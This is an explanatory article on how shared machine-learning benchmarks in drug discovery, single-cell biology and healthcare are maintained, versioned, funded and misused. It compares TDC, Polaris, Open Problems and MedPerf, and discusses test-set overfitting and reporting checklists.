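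Illumina's team won Arc's virtual cell competition with a score of 0.4399, ahead of two independent researchers with 0.3348, as DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports. Illumina (2026) credits the Billion Cell Atlas, its own large collection of perturbation experiments. The leading teams mostly started from the measured effects of silencing the same genes in other cell lines and adapted them to the new lines. Public data made this possible, since 298 of the 300 test genes already appeared in experiments on two other lines.

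Arc's analysis, as DeepTech深科技 describes it, found that two submissions with identical average effects could differ by 0.004 in score just because the teams generated the single cells differently, while the third and fourth teams were only about 0.002 apart. The models also predicted too many affected genes. In the leaderboard cell lines, silencing a gene typically changed 22 to 44 others significantly, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500.

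## Maintaining shared benchmarks and getting them used

Arc Institute could correct its scoring rules between the two editions of the Virtual Cell Challenge because it ran the competition and had staff to rewrite the program. Many benchmarks have nobody to maintain them. A research group publishes a paper, uploads the data and moves on, while other groups keep using the data, sometimes in altered copies.

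### What goes wrong after publication

Tox21 began as a competition to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would be toxic in a set of laboratory tests. It later joined MoleculeNet, which quickly became the most widely used collection of benchmarks for molecules. According to *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025), MoleculeNet changed the preprocessing and how the data were split into training and test sets. Two papers can therefore report "Tox21" scores from different versions of the benchmark. The paper also presents a rebuilt leaderboard that runs submitted models automatically.

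A benchmark can also contain errors from the start. LIT-PCBA tests whether a model can pick out the molecules that act on a given protein. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports 2,491 inactive molecules that appear in both the training and the validation data. The data for one protein, ALDH1, also contain 323 pairs of very similar active molecules with one molecule in each set. A model trained on this split can score well by memorising molecules.

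Users can misuse even a careful benchmark. MassSpecGym tests whether models can identify a molecule from its mass spectrum, the pattern of masses that appears when an instrument breaks the molecule apart. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) audited how researchers had used the benchmark and found that test information could leak in through helper programs, such as one that predicts a molecule's chemical formula. Version 1.5 of the benchmark supplies one implementation of each metric, reference versions of the leading models and an AI workflow that audits new methods.

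Numbered releases of data and code would let readers see which version of Tox21 a paper had used, and an automatic test could have caught the identical molecules in LIT-PCBA. A benchmark also needs a way to add new models, or its ranking soon becomes outdated. Someone, usually paid, has to do this work for years, and it achieves little unless researchers use the benchmark in their papers.

### Four platforms

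Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) is a collection of drug development datasets from a Harvard Medical School laboratory. Polaris is a platform for predicting the properties of molecules. Open Problems in Single-Cell Analysis ranks programs that analyse data from individual cells, and MedPerf tests medical models on data that stay inside hospitals. They differ most in what a participant has to submit:

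| | Run by | Same for every model | Participants submit | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDC | A university laboratory | Test set and choice of metric | Scores | Test tasks in 2025 and 2026 papers |
| Polaris | Drug companies and research institutes | Dataset version, split and metric code | Predictions scored by Polaris's software | Test tasks in 2025 and 2026 papers |
| Open Problems | A community project with a core team | Datasets, metrics and computing system | Code | 97 methods in July 2026 |
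| MedPerf | MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities | Data preparation and metrics | A packaged model | 41 models at 32 sites in a 2022 competition |

The last column counts different things for different platforms, such as methods on a leaderboard or hospitals in a competition, so it does not rank the platforms by popularity.

TDC's best-known tasks concern ADMET, meaning how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. TDC's *ADMET Benchmark Group* describes a scaffold split that keeps molecules with the same core structure together and holds out 20% of each dataset for testing. For yes-or-no outcomes, the metric is AUROC when the two classes are similar in size and AUPRC when positive cases are much rarer. TDC's *Leaderboard Guidelines* let developers divide the remaining data into training and validation parts as they like,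 but require at least five independent runs so that the leaderboard can show an average and a standard deviation.

Polaris leaves fewer choices to the developer. Its *Reproducible Machine Learning in Drug Discovery* (2025) explains that people who say they used "Dataset X" have often applied different filters or used different versions of the file. Nobody can change a dataset on Polaris after upload, so any correction must be a new version. Polaris also stores the exact rows in each part of the split and one program for each metric. The shared program matters because some people take logarithms before calculating an error and others do not.

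These rules let researchers compare published numbers without rerunning the older model. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025) tested a network called CheMeleon on 28 benchmarks from Polaris and TDC. The following year, *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) used the same splits and metrics and compared CheMeleon's published results with those of new models.

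A shared split and metric don't control for differences in tuning. The CheMeleon study did no hyperparameter search for any model, so a later group that tuned its own model would have an advantage.

### Submitting code instead of scores

Luecken, Gigante, Burkhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and benchmarking open problems in single-cell analysis*, describe how Open Problems runs all methods itself. A developer adds a model in four steps:

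1. The developer writes the method as a single script with a short file of settings, following the input and output format of the task.
2. The developer defines a container, so that the script always runs with the same software versions.
3. The developer submits the script to the project's public code repository, where automatic tests run it in the cloud.
4. The volunteers who lead the task, together with the core team, review the submission. If they accept it, the results appear on the website.

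Every task also includes two control methods. One guesses at random and sets the 0 of each metric's scale, and the other uses the correct answer and sets the 1. If random guessing scores 0.2 and the correct answer scores 1, a method that scores 0.6 gets a scaled score of 0.5.

Because the platform has the code, it can rerun old methods whenever somebody adds a dataset or a metric. TDC and Polaris cannot do this with submitted scores or predictions. For example, the platform's task on communication between cells came from a published study that mainly compared databases and found that the ranking of methods varied between tests. After contributors revised the task and its metrics and the methods were rerun, methods that rely on how active genes are did better than those that rely on how specific genes are to a cell type.

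In July 2026, Open Problems listed 97 methods in 11 tasks, with 81 datasets. The paper by Luecken and colleagues reported the same number of datasets, but 171 methods in 12 tasks. Maintainers may have removed some methods, or the two sources may count variants differently.

MedPerf benchmarks models on data that cannot leave the hospital. Benchmark organisers package the data preparation, models and metrics as containers. Each hospital runs these on its own scans or records, checks the results and sends back only the scores. MedPerf's largest early test was a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours.

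### Paying for upkeep

Open Problems' *Who we are* lists the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, as lead sponsor since 2020, funding competitions, new data and infrastructure. Other partners provide computing and engineering, and the non-profit NumFOCUS now handles the project's finances. The same page credits 45 people as authors or contributors, but one engineer, Robrecht Cannoodt, is credited on nine of the 11 tasks. If he or the main sponsor left, much of the platform would probably stop being updated.

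Written rules make a shared benchmark a little less dependent on particular maintainers. Open Problems' *Governance* (2025) gives each task a leader who handles contributions. A routine change passes if nobody objects within a reasonable time, such as 72 hours, and the core team settles disputes by majority vote. A new volunteer can therefore take over a task without working out who decides what.

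Polaris lists seven drug companies among its partners, along with Valence Labs and the Montreal institute Mila. Companies can afford engineers and know which predictions matter to chemists, but they can reassign those engineers and have commercial reasons to prefer some benchmarks to others.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* announces a new fund that pools private, public and industry money for scientific software. In February 2026 the organisers of five benchmarking efforts, including the protein structure competition CASP, formed a consortium called BEACON. According to Conscience's *Introducing BEACON* (2026), the consortium will provide infrastructure and expertise, but it is also asking industry to help sustain the work.

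### Scattered benchmarks and missing code

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also held a workshop on benchmarks for biological AI. In the workshop's report, *Benchmarking and Evaluation of AI Models in Biology* (July 2025), Fahsbender, Andersson and colleagues write that data, models, leaderboards and papers are spread over many sites, so researchers struggle to find the right benchmark or compare results between studies. They also blame academic incentives, which reward speed and novelty more than maintaining code.

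Their second complaint is that the data are biased. Researchers tend to study genes that are already well known, and large biomedical collections represent some ancestries better than others and one sex better than the other. Studies that find nothing often stay unpublished. On a benchmark built from such data, a model will score well for doing well in areas that are already well understood.

This diagnosis is expert opinion rather than measurement, and some of the participants, including a founder of Open Problems, run benchmarks themselves. The participants recommend a central platform, better data made specifically for testing, and a willingness to retire old benchmarks.

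Wu and colleagues estimated that 74% of papers on AI in healthcare used private data or shared no code. The estimate combines papers from three specialist conferences, where about 60% to 70% used public data, with papers from PubMed, the main index of medical journals, where about 25% did. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to any code. Papers on health records shared code least often.

Code was scarcer than public data. Only seven of the 30 papers that the researchers read themselves shared any code, so at least 23 (77%) lacked code, public data or both. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 74% estimate is about right. The keyword search also counted any link to a code-sharing site, even if the code there was incomplete or failed to run.

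Papers with both public data and shared code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither. That may persuade some authors to share, but strong groups may be more likely both to share and to be cited. Conferences that require code have much higher sharing rates than journals. Wu and colleagues recommend that journals also require code, since code, unlike patient records, generally poses no privacy risk.

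### Tuning to a fixed test set

One objection to shared benchmarks is that every score reported on the same test set reveals something about its answers. Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no cases, half of them positive, and reports the accuracy of each submission. A user submits 101 sets of random guesses, which all score close to 50%. The user then reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 101 sets for each case. The vote will be right on about 64% of the test cases but only 50% of new ones. With 4,000 test cases, the same method would reach only about 55% on the test set.

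Honest researchers do a milder version of this when they keep the ideas that raise the test score and drop the rest, and many groups do so for years on the same data. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a paper from another field, gives the example of the ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle competition. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

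The usual remedy is to withhold some of the test answers. The competition site Kaggle shows live scores on one part of the test set and bases the final ranking on another. Open Problems downloads all its data from public repositories, so developers can see the answers. Polaris' software does not display the test labels, but Polaris' *Submit to a Benchmark* describes this as protection against accidental access, which is a weaker aim than preventing deliberate cheating.

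Blind challenges go further because they use unpublished measurements. OpenADMET, a project that produces open data on drug properties, ran one with the company Expansion Therapeutics from October 2025 to January 2026. OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* reports more than 370 participants and 4,000 submissions. Participants predicted nine properties of late-stage compounds from data on earlier ones, as chemists in a real project would have to. But each challenge needs new experiments, and the data become an ordinary fixed benchmark once the organisers release the answers.

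### Working only on what the benchmark contains

Fahsbender and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Researchers may neglect questions that no leaderboard covers. MIMIC is a likely example in healthcare, since Wu and colleagues found that more than 28% of recent papers at the ML4H conference used it.

A single benchmark may not yet suit some parts of biology. *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that link genetic variation to traits across populations. These models are used at different stages of the analysis, and their reported metrics cannot be compared. A common task would have to be set at one stage, and methods designed for the others would score poorly or be left out.

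However, a clear task can bring new people into a field. Competitions based on Open Problems tasks attracted more than 260 participants in 2021 and 1,600 in 2022. Luecken and colleagues report that several top performers had never worked with single-cell data, yet substantially outperformed the best existing methods. The narrowing is most harmful when nobody can change the tasks. A platform can limit it by adding new tasks and retiring old ones, though someone still has to notice which tasks are missing.

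### Many competing standards

At least four published benchmarks compare methods for batch integration, which removes technical differences between experiments so that researchers can analyse the cells together. Together they cover 19 methods and 18 metrics, but each uses its own selection of datasets and metrics, and their recommended methods differ. Intensive care also had many benchmarks before YAIB.

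A new central platform can easily become one more competitor. It helps more when it absorbs existing benchmarks, as Polaris has done with datasets from TDC. However, a collection that changes a benchmark's split but keeps its name makes matters worse, as the Tox21 case shows. Anyone moving a benchmark has to copy its split, preprocessing and metric unchanged, or give the result a new name.

Having several benchmarks can be useful. A method that came first in all four comparisons of batch integration would have a stronger claim to being the best than one that led a single official ranking. But this holds only if the benchmarks stay stable and all test the same methods.

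### Data that outsiders cannot see

Hospitals often cannot publish their records, and even MIMIC requires users to complete training and sign an agreement. When data cannot be stored centrally, Fahsbender and colleagues suggest federated systems. MedPerf and MEDS-DEV are two such systems.

Federated testing systems make scores comparable, but developers cannot fully check the results. If a model does badly at one hospital, they cannot look at the scans to find out whether the model failed, the labels were wrong or the local staff prepared the data incorrectly. Every hospital also needs somebody to install and run the software. A sensible compromise is to develop methods on public data and use federated tests to see whether their ranking holds elsewhere.

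### Adapting other people's code

Platforms that run every model themselves first have to get the code working, which is one reason DrEval included only three outside models when it appeared. Open Problems shifts much of this work to each model's developer, who knows the code best and gets a place in the ranking in return.

The drawback is that the ranking then includes only methods that somebody has adapted. Polaris and TDC require less, so they can attract more models, but a user who wants to apply a leading model to new data may find that its code does not run.

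### What reporting rules can do

TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items to report in papers on clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. The items include where the data came from, who was eligible, how the researchers prepared the data and handled missing values, and how they measured performance.

When a paper follows a reporting guideline, readers can see when two scores came from different cohorts or outcome definitions. This would have helped the researchers who tried to rebuild the patient groups of the MIMIC mortality studies from written descriptions.

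A written description of preprocessing cannot be run, and it can leave out details. For example, "We carried the last value forward" leaves unclear how the researchers handled the time before the first measurement, or whether they removed impossible values first. Wu and colleagues add that authors can fill in a checklist wrongly, and that many studies reuse older preprocessing code that nobody has audited. Someone reading the paper would not discover an error in that code.

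The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes an item on whether data and code are available, but authors can satisfy it by reporting that they are not. A study of one hospital's private records can therefore meet every item and still report a score that nobody outside the hospital can recompute. If the authors also published their code for selecting the cohort and preprocessing the data, another hospital could adapt it to its own records and test a rival model under the same rules, without access to the first hospital's patient records.
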